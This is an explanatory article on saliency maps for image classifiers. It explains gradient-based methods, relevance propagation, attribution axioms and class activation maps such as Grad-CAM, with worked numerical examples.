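# Explanation by Features: Saliency Maps for Image Classifiers

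## What is an explanation by features, and what is a saliency map?

An explanation by features identifies the parts of the input that influenced one decision of a machine-learning model. These parts can be words in a document, entries in a patient's record or regions of a photograph. For image classifiers, the usual form is the saliency map, a grid the size of the image whose values give the importance of each pixel or region to a chosen class. Most saliency maps are post-hoc, meaning that they explain an already trained model without changing it.

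A saliency map is a claim about how much each pixel of an image counted in a classifier's calculation, though "counted" can mean several different things. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for computer vision, puts saliency maps first among four families of methods and sums up their purpose in the question "Where does the model look?" The word "look" is figurative, since every pixel enters the calculation.

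### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier is a function that takes a photograph and returns a list of numbers, one per class. ResNet-50, which many studies of explanation use, typically takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the input is 150,528 numbers. The output is 1,000 numbers, one for each class in ImageNet-1K, a large collection of labelled photographs with classes such as "barn" and "flagpole". The network computes the output by multiplying and adding, using millions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights gradually, over many labelled photographs, so that the correct class tends to get the highest number. No one writes a rule for what a barn looks like, and it is hard to work one out from the trained weights.

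A class score is the number that a classifier gives to one class, and it comes in two versions. The raw score S_c, or logit, is what the last layer computes for class c. The softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one: P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k), where the sum runs over all classes. The choice of version matters for an explanation because the probability of one class can rise only because the raw score of another falls. Suppose there are two classes, "flagpole" with a raw score of 5 and "barn" with a raw score of 4. The probability of "flagpole" is then 0.73. If the barn score drops to 2, the probability of "flagpole" rises to 0.95, although its raw score is unchanged. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), an early and influential paper on saliency maps, uses raw scores and gives this side effect as the reason when it describes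 generating images typical of a class.

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network. Each convolutional layer slides small filters across the grids from the previous layer, and each filter gives a high value wherever a certain pattern appears. The grid of values from one filter is a feature map. Early filters tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger arrangements such as a wheel or a face. The grids also shrink through the network. The last feature maps are only 7 by 7, so each cell covers a large block of the photograph.

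The other main design, the vision transformer, cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers, rather than using a stack of such filters. In every layer, it updates each list with a weighted mixture of all the lists. These weights, called attention weights, vary from image to image.

The gradient of a class score is the list of rates at which the score changes as each input value changes slightly. For ResNet-50 and the class "flagpole", the list has 150,528 entries. If the entry for one pixel's red value is 0.2, then raising that value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.002. Back-propagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole list in a single backward pass. The rates hold only near the image in question, where Simonyan and colleagues approximate the score as S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, with the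 gradient w as the weights.

### One mistake, explained in three ways

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) uses a photograph of a barn that ResNet-50 had labelled "flagpole". Participants had to predict whether the classifier would label it "barn" or "flagpole". Someone who sees only the photograph will tend to answer "barn", so an explanation has to account for why the classifier gave a different label.

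In *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021) describe three popular classes of explanation, which differ in what they show the user.

Explanation by examples presents cases from the training data that strongly influenced the model's inference. For the barn, Yang, Vong and colleagues displayed two training photographs of barns and two of flagpoles. They chose the four that were most likely to lead a simulated learner, a modified ResNet-50, to the classifier's answer. Other systems use simpler selection methods. In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) retrieved the training images whose activations in the last convolutional layer were most similar to those of the input. However, a training image can resemble the input without influencing the decision much.

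Explanation by features uses the photograph itself. Yang, Folke and Shafto define it as drawing attention to "sub-components of an instance of the data that influence the output ...". The saliency map for the barn gave more weight to the weathervane than to the building. A viewer who knows what barns look like can suspect from this that the classifier has made a mistake, and can guess how, because a weathervane on its rod looks somewhat like a flagpole.

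Mimic learning replaces the classifier with a simpler model that behaves similarly and that a person can read. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a well-known example, LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means the method needs only the model's inputs and outputs. Applied to the barn, LIME would divide the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring, similar pixels. It would then hide random sets of them, record the flagpole score each time, and fit a weighted sum, with one weight per superpixel, as the mimic. This mimic holds only for variations on this photograph, and a large weight on the patch with the weathervane would explain the mistake.

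The distinction between mimic learning and explanation by features is not sharp. Yang, Folke and Shafto place LIME under mimic learning and SHAP, a related method that also fits a weighted sum, under explanation by features, but they note that the two classes can turn into each other. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, count LIME among the saliency methods. That choice is more practical for comparing maps, because the viewer judges the image regions that LIME highlights and never sees the mimic.

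The three classes illustrate a broader framework, Bayesian Teaching, which treats an explanation as something that a teacher selects in order to shift a learner's beliefs. Yang, Folke and Shafto break explanation methods into four components:

- The target inference, Θ, is what the user should come to know about the model, for example that it labels this photograph "flagpole".
- The explanation, x, is what the user receives: four training images, a saliency map, a small table of weights.
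- The learner model, P_L(Θ|x), is a mathematical assumption about how the user gets from the explanation to the target inference.
- The teacher model, P_T(x|Θ), is the rule for selecting an explanation. It favours candidates that would lead the learner to the target, in proportion to P_L(Θ|x) · P(x), where P(x) can express a preference for simpler explanations.

The learner model is the component that method papers most often leave implicit. RISE, for example, is a method that hides random parts of an image and records the class score. Its explanation is a mask, a grid that marks which parts of the image stay visible, and its learner model is the classifier itself, run on the masked image. The calculation involves no human, so a mask that preserves the classifier's answer may still mislead a human viewer. Yang, Folke and Shafto aim for human understanding, so they conclude that any test of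 a component has to be a user study. A developer who only wants to know whether a map accurately reflects the classifier can learn a lot without participants.

### The saliency map as a function

A formal definition comes from Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*. Let x be an image of W by H pixels, c a class, and f the classifier, so that f(x, c) is the probability that x belongs to c. A saliency method is a function g that takes all three and returns a map:

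g(x, c, f) = e, with e ∈ [0, 1]^(W×H)

Each entry of e is the importance of one pixel of x to the classification of x as c. The number a method assigns to a part of the input is called that part's attribution. Many methods also assign negative attributions to parts that count against the class, which a map limited to values from 0 to 1 cannot display directly.

Because the class c is an input, one photograph has as many saliency maps as there are classes. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on a picture that Google's Inception network labeled "electric guitar" (probability 0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). The three explanations kept different regions of the picture. The guitar was acoustic, and the explanation for "electric guitar" kept the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have. A map is therefore incomplete without a stated class. It also needs a stated image, because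 the fretboard mattered in this photograph and the map doesn't show what the network does with other guitars.

The term "saliency map" has an older meaning in vision science. Itti and Koch (2001) trace it to a 1985 model of visual attention by Koch and Ullman, which used a two-dimensional map of how conspicuous the stimulus is at every location. Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998), in *A model of saliency-based visual attention for rapid scene analysis*, built a computer version. It combines image features at several scales into one map, then selects locations in order of decreasing saliency to model where attention goes. The implementation by Niebur and Koch used intensity, two colour contrasts, four orientations and change over time as features. Such a map depends only on the image, not on a classifier or a class, and researchers can check it against recordings of human eye movements. A map of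 a classifier's decision must be checked against the classifier instead, and it may peak in a part of the image that people would not look at.

### Scores, selections and displays

Some explanations give every part of the image a score, while others select a few parts and treat them all alike. Zhou and colleagues point out that a selection is often made by keeping the k highest-scoring features from a scored map, and that the choice of k matters. A small k can miss parts that mattered, while a large k makes them hard to distinguish from parts that did not. Ribeiro and colleagues set k to 10 superpixels for the guitar picture.

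Simonyan and colleagues used thresholds on saliency maps to locate objects in photographs. They took the pixels above the 95% quantile of the saliency values as a sample of the object and those below the 30% quantile as a sample of the background. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the first group would be about the top 2,500 of 50,176. They gave the colours of both samples to a segmentation program, which filled in the rest of the object. They needed this step because a saliency map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object. The resulting silhouette depends as much on the photograph's colours as on the classifier, so the classifier did not necessarily use all of it.

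There are also several ways to display the map. A heatmap lays a semi-transparent colour scale, often from blue to red, over the photograph. This shows differences between scores but tints the photograph. If the software stretches each map to fill the colour scale, the pixel with the highest score turns red even when all the scores are tiny. An outline leaves the photograph clear but hides differences between scores, so a region just above the threshold looks as important as the peak. A cut-out keeps the selected regions and paints the rest grey, as in the guitar example. In a cut-out of the barn photograph, the viewer might see only a weathervane on a grey field, and couldn't tell that the photograph had included a barn or that the barn had scored low.

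Yang, Vong and colleagues compared a colour heatmap with a version that blurred the unimportant pixels, with roughly 200 participants for each, and found no significant difference in how well people predicted the classifier's behaviour. Both displays leave the whole scene roughly visible, so the result provides little evidence about outlines or cut-outs. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) examines more broadly how the design of the display, as distinct from the content of the map, affects people's judgement of whether a map captures an object.

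### Three meanings of "important"

The formal definition describes each entry of the map as the "importance" of a pixel but does not specify what importance means. Zhou and colleagues note that different works have defined a pixel's contribution as sensitivity, relevance, local influence, a Shapley value (a way of dividing a joint result among the members of a team) or the activation of filters. Most of these definitions are versions of one of three ideas.

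- Sensitivity: a part is important if a slight change in it changes the class score a lot.
- Effect of removal: a part is important if the class score falls when the part is removed.
- Share: a part is important if it accounts for a large portion of the class score, where the portions of all parts add up to the whole.

A classifier with two pixels helps show how sensitivity, removal and share differ. Let the score be S = 10a + 2b, where a and b are the brightness of the two pixels, and take an image with a = 0.1 and b = 1. The score is 3. The first pixel is far more important by sensitivity, because the score changes at a rate of 10 with its brightness and 2 with the second pixel's. Removal reverses the order, because turning the first pixel black lowers the score by 1 and turning the second black lowers it by 2. The pixels' shares of the score are also 1 and 2, which add up to 3. Removal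 and share agree here because the score is a plain sum, but they can differ in a real network, where the effect of one pixel depends on the others. This is one reason why different methods produce different maps of the same decision.

Turning a pixel black was also a choice. A classifier needs a full grid of numbers, so a removed pixel has to be replaced by something. The replacement is the baseline, the input or fill value that stands for "this part is absent". Black, grey and blur are common baselines. If the baseline in the two-pixel example is a mid-grey of 0.5, removing the first pixel raises the score from 3 to 7, so the pixel that supported the class with a black baseline now counts against it. Shares also depend on the baseline, because they divide up the difference between the score for the image and the score for the baseline, whereas the gradient at the image needs no baseline.

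Removing a feature is easier in text than in an image, because a word can just be deleted. A 2016 blog post on *LIME* describes a classifier that gave a newsgroup message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. LIME assigned weights of 0.14 and 0.12 to "Host" and "NNTP", two words from the message's header. Deleting both words lowered the probability to about 0.31, as expected from subtracting their weights. To remove a weathervane from an image, someone has to decide what to put in its place before computing how much it mattered.

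## How do gradients and relevance rules score each pixel?

Gradient methods score a pixel by how fast the class score changes when the pixel changes slightly. They don't remove anything from the image, so they avoid the problem of choosing a replacement. The simplest gradient method needs one backward pass through the network, but its maps have several faults. Researchers have proposed a series of fixes, some of which reintroduce a baseline. All these methods need access to the network's internal calculations, so none of them is model-agnostic.

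### The gradient map

Since the gradient acts as a set of weights on the pixel values near the image in question, the size of each weight can serve as a measure of importance. Simonyan and colleagues turn the gradient into a saliency map in three steps:

1. Run the photograph forward through the network to get the raw score S_c of the chosen class.
2. Back-propagate from S_c to the input, which gives a rate of change w for every red, green and blue value.
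3. For each pixel, ignore the signs of its three rates and keep the largest.

The saliency of the pixel in row i and column j is therefore

M_ij = max_k |w_ijk|

where k runs over the three colour channels. A pixel with rates of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 gets a saliency of 0.5. High values mark the pixels that need to change least to move the score most, and Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object. They tested this in the localisation part of the 2013 ImageNet challenge by drawing boxes around the objects that they had outlined with the help of the maps. The boxes had an error rate of 46.4%, with five guesses allowed per image. The winning entry, whose training had included object locations, had an error rate of 29.9%. The gradient of a network trained only on image labels thus carries a good deal of information about where objects are.

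Dropping the signs hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. This may matter little for photographs. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that absolute values gave clearer maps on ImageNet. They suggest this is because the sign depends on whether an object is lighter or darker than its background. For example, a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient, while a white ball on a dark background has a positive one. The sign is more useful for handwritten digits that are always white.

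The idea is older than deep image classifiers. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues fitted a smooth approximation to the classifier and used its local gradients as "explanation vectors". In one example, the approximation that followed the classifier most closely gave useful gradients at the boundary between two classes but zero vectors inside each class, where the classifier was flat. A smoother approximation gave non-zero gradients there too, but matched the classifier less well. Flat regions cause the same problem in deep networks.

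### Why raw maps look noisy

A raw gradient map usually shows scattered speckles, denser on the object than elsewhere. Smilkov and colleagues consider several explanations. The speckles might be accurate, if the network relies on pixels scattered across the image, or they might come from sharp, meaningless fluctuations in the gradient.

The second explanation is based on the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which most convolutional networks apply after each weighted sum. It keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The score is then a surface made of many flat facets, and the gradient jumps at every crease between them. Training optimizes for correct classification, not specifically for slopes that vary smoothly.

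To illustrate this, Smilkov and colleagues moved one image a tiny distance in a random direction. All the images along the way looked the same to a human, and the network classified every one correctly. Yet the rates for the red, green and blue values of a single pixel changed considerably, even relative to the largest rate in the image. This shows that such fluctuations occur, but not that they cause all of the speckle. Smilkov and colleagues present that explanation as a conjecture.

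A few pixels often have far higher gradients than the rest, and a colour scale that includes them leaves the map almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile, which would affect about 500 pixels in a 224 by 224 image.

### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

One way to get cleaner pictures is to change the rules of the backward pass. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this with deconvolution, which they designed to show what pattern in an image had caused a particular activation in a feature map. They keep that activation, set all others in its layer to zero, and run the network's operations in reverse:

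- Unpooling reverses max-pooling, an operation that shrinks a feature map by keeping only the highest value in each small block. The forward pass records the position of each maximum in a "switch", and unpooling puts the value back there.
- Rectification replaces negative values with zero.
- Filtering applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

Simonyan and colleagues showed that deconvolution is almost the same calculation as back-propagation. The unpooling and filtering steps match exactly, and only the treatment of ReLUs differs. Let X be the value that entered a ReLU on the forward pass and R the signal that arrives from the layer above on the backward pass. Back-propagation passes R on if X is positive, whereas deconvolution passes R on if R is positive, regardless of X.

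Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two conditions. They had built a network without max-pooling, so there were no switches, and deconvolution from its higher layers failed to produce sharp, recognisable structures. Their method, guided backpropagation, passes R on only if both X and R are positive. Four ReLUs with different combinations of signs show the effect:

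| X (forward) | R (backward) | Gradient passes | Deconvolution passes | Guided backpropagation passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pattern of active ReLUs replaces the missing switches by making the result depend on the particular image. Springenberg and colleagues also added max-pooling to the trained network so that deconvolution would have switches, and guided backpropagation still produced cleaner pictures than deconvolution did.

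The cleaner pictures come at a price, because a negative signal is evidence that a unit lowers the score, and both methods throw it away. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a small network in which this goes wrong:

A(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the output is 1. If x₂ dropped to 0, the output would rise to 2, so x₂ matters. But the signal that reaches x₂'s ReLU in the backward pass is −1, and both deconvolution and guided backpropagation replace it with 0. A viewer of the map would conclude that x₂ had no influence.

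Smilkov and colleagues found guided backpropagation the sharpest of the methods they compared, but prone to fail on images with a uniform background. It was also the worst at separating two objects in one photograph, such as a cat and a dog, when they made a map for each class. Sharpness is therefore poor evidence that a map is accurate, especially since, as Nguyen and colleagues note, some saliency methods give similar maps even after the network's weights are randomised.

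### Gradient times input

The gradient also ignores how much of a feature the image contains. The two-pixel classifier S = 10a + 2b, with a = 0.1 and b = 1, has gradients of 10 and 2, although the pixels contribute 1 and 2 to the score. Multiplying each gradient by the value of its pixel gives the contributions:

R_i = x_i · ∂S_c/∂x_i

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, trace gradient times input to a 2016 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues, who proposed it to make maps sharper. Ancona and colleagues think the difference between local and global attribution justifies it better. A local attribution, such as the plain gradient, shows how to change the input in order to change the score, which suits someone who wants to fool a classifier with tiny alterations to a photograph. A global attribution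 estimates what each feature contributed to the score compared with a baseline, which is closer to what most people want from an explanation. The two are the same only when the model is linear.

The product retains its sign, so a display can show positive values in red and negative ones in blue. Smilkov and colleagues point out two side effects of the multiplication. If black has the value 0, a black pixel always gets an attribution of 0, so the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. The multiplication also copies edges from the photograph into the map, so part of the gain in sharpness may come from the photograph rather than the network.

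### SmoothGrad

If the speckle comes from rapid fluctuations in the gradient, averaging over nearby images should remove much of it. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the photograph, computes the gradient map of the noisy copy, repeats this n times and takes the mean:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + noise), with noise drawn from N(0, σ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Smilkov and colleagues got good results with σ between 10% and 20% of the range of pixel values, or about 25 to 50 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Averaging over more than 50 noisy copies hardly changed the maps. The same averaging works with other gradient methods, including guided backpropagation. Adding noise to the images during training also made the maps sharper, and combining this with averaging worked best.

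The paper's evidence for SmoothGrad is visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients, with the largest improvement where the object had a uniform background. By "coherent" they mean that the highlights fall on the object rather than the background. If a classifier did rely on scattered background pixels, an accurate map would be incoherent, and smoothing might hide this from the viewer. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ground truth to check the maps against, and that the sharpening could have causes other than the one they propose.

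### Integrated Gradients

Averaging over small amounts of noise does little about flat regions. A network may have so much evidence for a class that a slight change in any one feature makes no difference, even though the feature raised the score a great deal. This is called saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

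The output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. If the input is x = 2 and the baseline is 0, the input raises the output from 0 to 1, yet the gradient at x = 2 is 0 because the function is flat there. Gradient times input is therefore also 0. SmoothGrad barely helps, because with a σ of 0.4, which is 20% of the range from 0 to 2, fewer than one noisy copy in a hundred would fall below x = 1, where the gradient is 1.

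Integrated Gradients measures the gradient along the whole way from the baseline to the input. If x′ is the baseline, the attribution of feature i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For a photograph and a black baseline, the method fades the photograph in from black, computes the gradient at every brightness, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average for each pixel by the total change in that pixel's value.

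In the saturation example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the path's length of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the result within 5% of the true value, though a highly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000. The attributions should add up to the input's score minus the baseline's score, so a user can check the approximation by adding them up and increase m if the total is off.

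The method's results still depend on the baseline. A pixel that has the same value in the image and the baseline gets an attribution of 0, so a black baseline leaves the black ball invisible in the map. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and has no recognisable content. For object recognition, they prefer black to random noise partly because it may give cleaner pictures of edges, a reason based on appearance rather than accuracy.

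### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Another approach divides the class score among the pixels. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) treats the score as a quantity of "relevance" at the output. The method, known as LRP, passes this relevance back layer by layer to the pixels. The total must stay the same in every layer, which Bach and colleagues compare to a conservation law.

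Each unit in the network passes its relevance to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its value. If a_i is the activation of input i, w_ik the weight of its connection to unit k, and R_k the relevance of unit k, then input i receives

R_(i←k) = R_k · a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the inputs to unit k. An input that feeds several units adds up what it receives from all of them.

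Suppose a unit has inputs of 1 and 2, with weights of 3 and −1. The inputs contribute 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × (−1) = −2, so the unit's value is 1. If this unit is the output, its relevance is also 1. The first input receives 1 × 3/1 = 3 and the second receives 1 × (−2)/1 = −2. The two shares sum to 1, as conservation requires.

The −2 means that the second input lowered the output, which would have been 3 without it. A negative attribution therefore marks an input that mattered, unlike an attribution of 0. Signs can also flip as relevance passes back through the network. If the same unit were deeper in the network and had a relevance of −1 because it lowered the class score, its inputs would receive −3 and 2. The second input would get a positive value because it reduced the output of a unit that was lowering the class score.

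*Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applied LRP to classifiers of tissue images and coloured the pixels that supported the class red and those that contradicted it blue. Signed attributions from other methods have a similar meaning. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades an eye disease from photographs of the retina, the edges of lesions had positive values and their interiors negative ones. They interpreted this as the network focusing on the boundaries. The sign of a single pixel is weak evidence, however, because Ancona and colleagues found that gradient-based methods, in which they include LRP, predicted signs poorly for Inception V3, a large image classifier.

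Conservation alone does not make a map meaningful. Bach and colleagues show this with a rule that divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. In the example above, the inputs would receive 0.6 and 0.4, which also add up to 1, but the input that lowered the score now appears to support the class. Bach and colleagues present LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, so the name does not specify which rule produced a map.

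The proportional rule also becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, the denominator is 0.1, and a unit with a relevance of 1 would pass back 30 and −29. The ε-rule prevents this by adding a small number ε to the size of the denominator. In the example, an ε of 1 would reduce the shares to about 2.7 and −2.6, but these add up to only 0.09, so most of the relevance is lost. The tissue study used ε = 1 in its final layer and another rule for the convolutional layers.

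Ancona and colleagues proved that the ε-rule gives exactly the same attributions as gradient times input when a network uses only ReLUs, ε is negligible, and each unit's bias (the constant added to its weighted sum) receives its own share of the relevance. The ε-rule therefore gives 0 in the saturation example, where the bias receives the entire score.

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, also works down through the layers, but it distributes the difference between the network's activations for the input and for a baseline. It gives the correct value of 1 in the saturation example. Ancona and colleagues found that it is faster than Integrated Gradients and approximates it well, except in networks that multiply features together.

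### What the axioms rule out

A developer needs some way to choose among the many rules available. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that experiments cannot easily settle the choice, because a strange map may come from a faulty method or from a network that behaves strangely. They propose starting instead from axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should have. Three matter most here.

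**Sensitivity** requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The gradient and gradient times input fail this requirement in the saturation example, and deconvolution and guided backpropagation fail it in network A. Sundararajan and colleagues say that LRP avoids the problem, but the result by Ancona and colleagues implies that its ε-rule fails in ReLU networks, just as gradient times input does.

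**Implementation invariance.** Two networks that give the same output for every possible input must get the same attributions, however differently they calculate it. Sundararajan and colleagues compare A with a second network:

B(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks always give the same output. If x₁ is below 1, both give 0, and otherwise both subtract 1 and x₂ from x₁, provided x₂ is not negative. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in A but 2 and −1 in B, and so does LRP if the biases receive no relevance. The scores differ between networks because DeepLIFT and LRP replace the gradient at each layer with a ratio of differences or of activations, and such ratios do not combine across layers as true gradients do. If the biases receive their share of the relevance, however,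 LRP assigns 3 and −1 in both networks, the same values as gradient times input.

How much this axiom matters depends on what the user wants to know. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defends it because without it, attributions could carry information about the architecture. But someone who wants to know how a particular network reached its answer may want that information. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) acknowledges that one can consider methods that depend on the implementation.

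**Completeness** requires the attributions to add up to the score for the input minus the score for the baseline. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad fail this requirement because their values are rates, not portions of a score. Gradient times input also fails, because its values for network A, 3 and −1, add up to 2, while the output rose only from 0 to 1. Completeness implies sensitivity, because if only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature must account for the whole change. It also lets us read each attribution as an amount of the score, so if the baseline score is zero, a feature with an attribution of 0.3 contributes 0.3 to the class score.

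Sundararajan and colleagues also argue that Integrated Gradients is the natural choice among the methods that satisfy all three. Any path from the baseline to the input gives such a method, such as one that brightens the left half of the photograph before the right. Only the straight path always gives equal attributions to two features that play identical roles and have equal values. But this argument covers only single-path methods, and the Shapley value, which averages over many paths, also treats such features equally.

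Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can disagree sharply. Suppose the score is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is zero for both, and the input is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Along the straight path, x₁ is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole score of 1. The Shapley value gives each feature 0.5, because neither could have raised the score alone. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, similarly argues that several sets of axioms lead to Integrated Gradients, which strengthens the case for it, but that each set fixes the type of method and the path in advance.

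Whichever axioms a method satisfies, a single number per pixel cannot capture what pixels do in combination. If the score is again the smaller of two features, and both equal 1, setting either to zero lowers the score by 1, which suggests an attribution of 1 for each. But setting both to zero also lowers the score by only 1, so the two attributions add up to twice the actual change. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they compare can match the effect of removing every possible group of features unless the model behaves linearly.

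### Cost and current use

The number of passes these methods need does not grow with the number of pixels, though each pass is slower on a larger image. By contrast, hiding 50,176 pixels one at a time would take 50,176 forward passes. The table shows the computation needed for one image and one class, and the result for the saturation example, where the output rose by 1.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Attribution at x = 2 |
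|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Deconvolution, guided backpropagation | 1 | 1, with altered ReLU rule | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | about 50 | about 50 | close to 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 | 20 to 300 | 1 |
| LRP (ε-rule) | 1 | 1, with relevance rule | 0 |
| DeepLIFT | 2 (image and baseline) | 1, with difference rule | 1 |

Combining methods multiplies the number of passes through the network. SmoothGrad with 50 copies on top of Integrated Gradients with 50 steps takes 2,500 forward and 2,500 backward passes. A graphics processor can handle many of these at once, so this is feasible for a single photograph, but a whole collection takes a lot of computing time.

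Captum, a widely used explanation library for the PyTorch framework, includes all of these methods. Ancona and colleagues showed that LRP's ε-rule and DeepLIFT need only a replacement for the gradient of each nonlinearity, which takes a few lines of code. The methods differ more in reputation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still treats Integrated Gradients as a standard method. In their 2025 survey, Nguyen and colleagues list SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients among the main improvements on the raw gradient, but mention deconvolution and guided backpropagation mostly as earlier attempts to reduce noise. They consider the real breakthrough to be the move from scoring single pixels to weighting whole feature maps, and describe Grad-CAM, which does this, as the method that became standard.

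## How do class activation maps and attention-based maps find image regions?

Class activation methods score regions rather than single pixels. They take the feature maps from a late layer of a convolutional network, weight each one for the chosen class, and sum them to form a coarse map of the image. Vision transformers mix information between image patches through attention weights, so many saliency maps for these models start from those weights.

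### Why the last convolutional layer?

Early feature maps are detailed, but they respond to edges and colours that many classes share. In older networks such as VGG-16, the convolutional layers are followed by fully connected layers, where every unit combines values from all positions and no longer corresponds to any place in the image. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) therefore expect the last convolutional layers to offer the best compromise between class-specific information and spatial detail. Units in these layers respond to class-specific patterns such as parts of objects, and a high value in the top-left cell of a feature map still means that the pattern appeared near the top left of the image.

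In the barn photograph, one feature map might respond to thin upright rods and another to wooden walls. If the rod map has a large weight for "flagpole", the combined map will peak at the weathervane.

### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, derived class activation mapping, or CAM, from networks that end in global average pooling. This operation reduces each feature map to one number, the average of its cells. A single layer then computes each class score as a weighted sum of these numbers. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a sum, which differs from an average only by a constant factor. If f_k(x, y) is the value of feature map k at cell (x, y), and w_k^c is the weight between that map and class c, the raw score is

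S_c = Σ_k w_k^c · Σ_(x,y) f_k(x, y)

They leave out the bias, which had little effect on accuracy. Since the order of addition doesn't matter, the network would reach the same score by weighting the feature maps cell by cell and then adding up the cells:

S_c = Σ_(x,y) M_c(x, y), where M_c(x, y) = Σ_k w_k^c · f_k(x, y)

The grid M_c is the class activation map. Its cells add up to the class score, so each cell's value is its exact share of the score. However, the shares are for cells of the last layer, not for pixels. Earlier layers mix information from neighbouring pixels, so a cell may depend on parts of the photograph outside the block it covers in the display.

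The weights differ between classes, so the maps do too. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

CAM works only if global average pooling and one weighted sum follow the last convolutional layer. ResNet-50 has this design, but VGG-16 and AlexNet do not. To use CAM on them, Zhou and colleagues removed the fully connected layers, added a convolutional layer and pooling, and trained the modified networks further on 1.3 million images. The share of images with a wrong top guess rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. Adding two more convolutional layers lowered AlexNet's error to 44.9%. The retraining is a bigger problem than the lost accuracy, because the map then explains the modified network, not the one the user wanted to understand.

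### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM replaces the weights of the last layer with gradients, which any convolutional network can provide without retraining. It has five steps:

1. Run the photograph forward, keeping the feature maps A^k of the last convolutional layer and the raw score S_c of the chosen class.
2. Back-propagate from S_c, but only as far as those feature maps. This gives a gradient for every cell.
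3. Average the gradient over the Z cells of each feature map to get its weight: α_k^c = (1/Z) · Σ_(i,j) ∂S_c/∂A_ij^k.
4. Add up the weighted feature maps and replace negative values with zero: L_c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k^c · A^k).
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph by interpolating between cells.

In a network that CAM can be applied to, the gradient is w_k^c at every cell of feature map k. The average gradient is therefore also w_k^c, and Grad-CAM produces the positive part of the CAM map.

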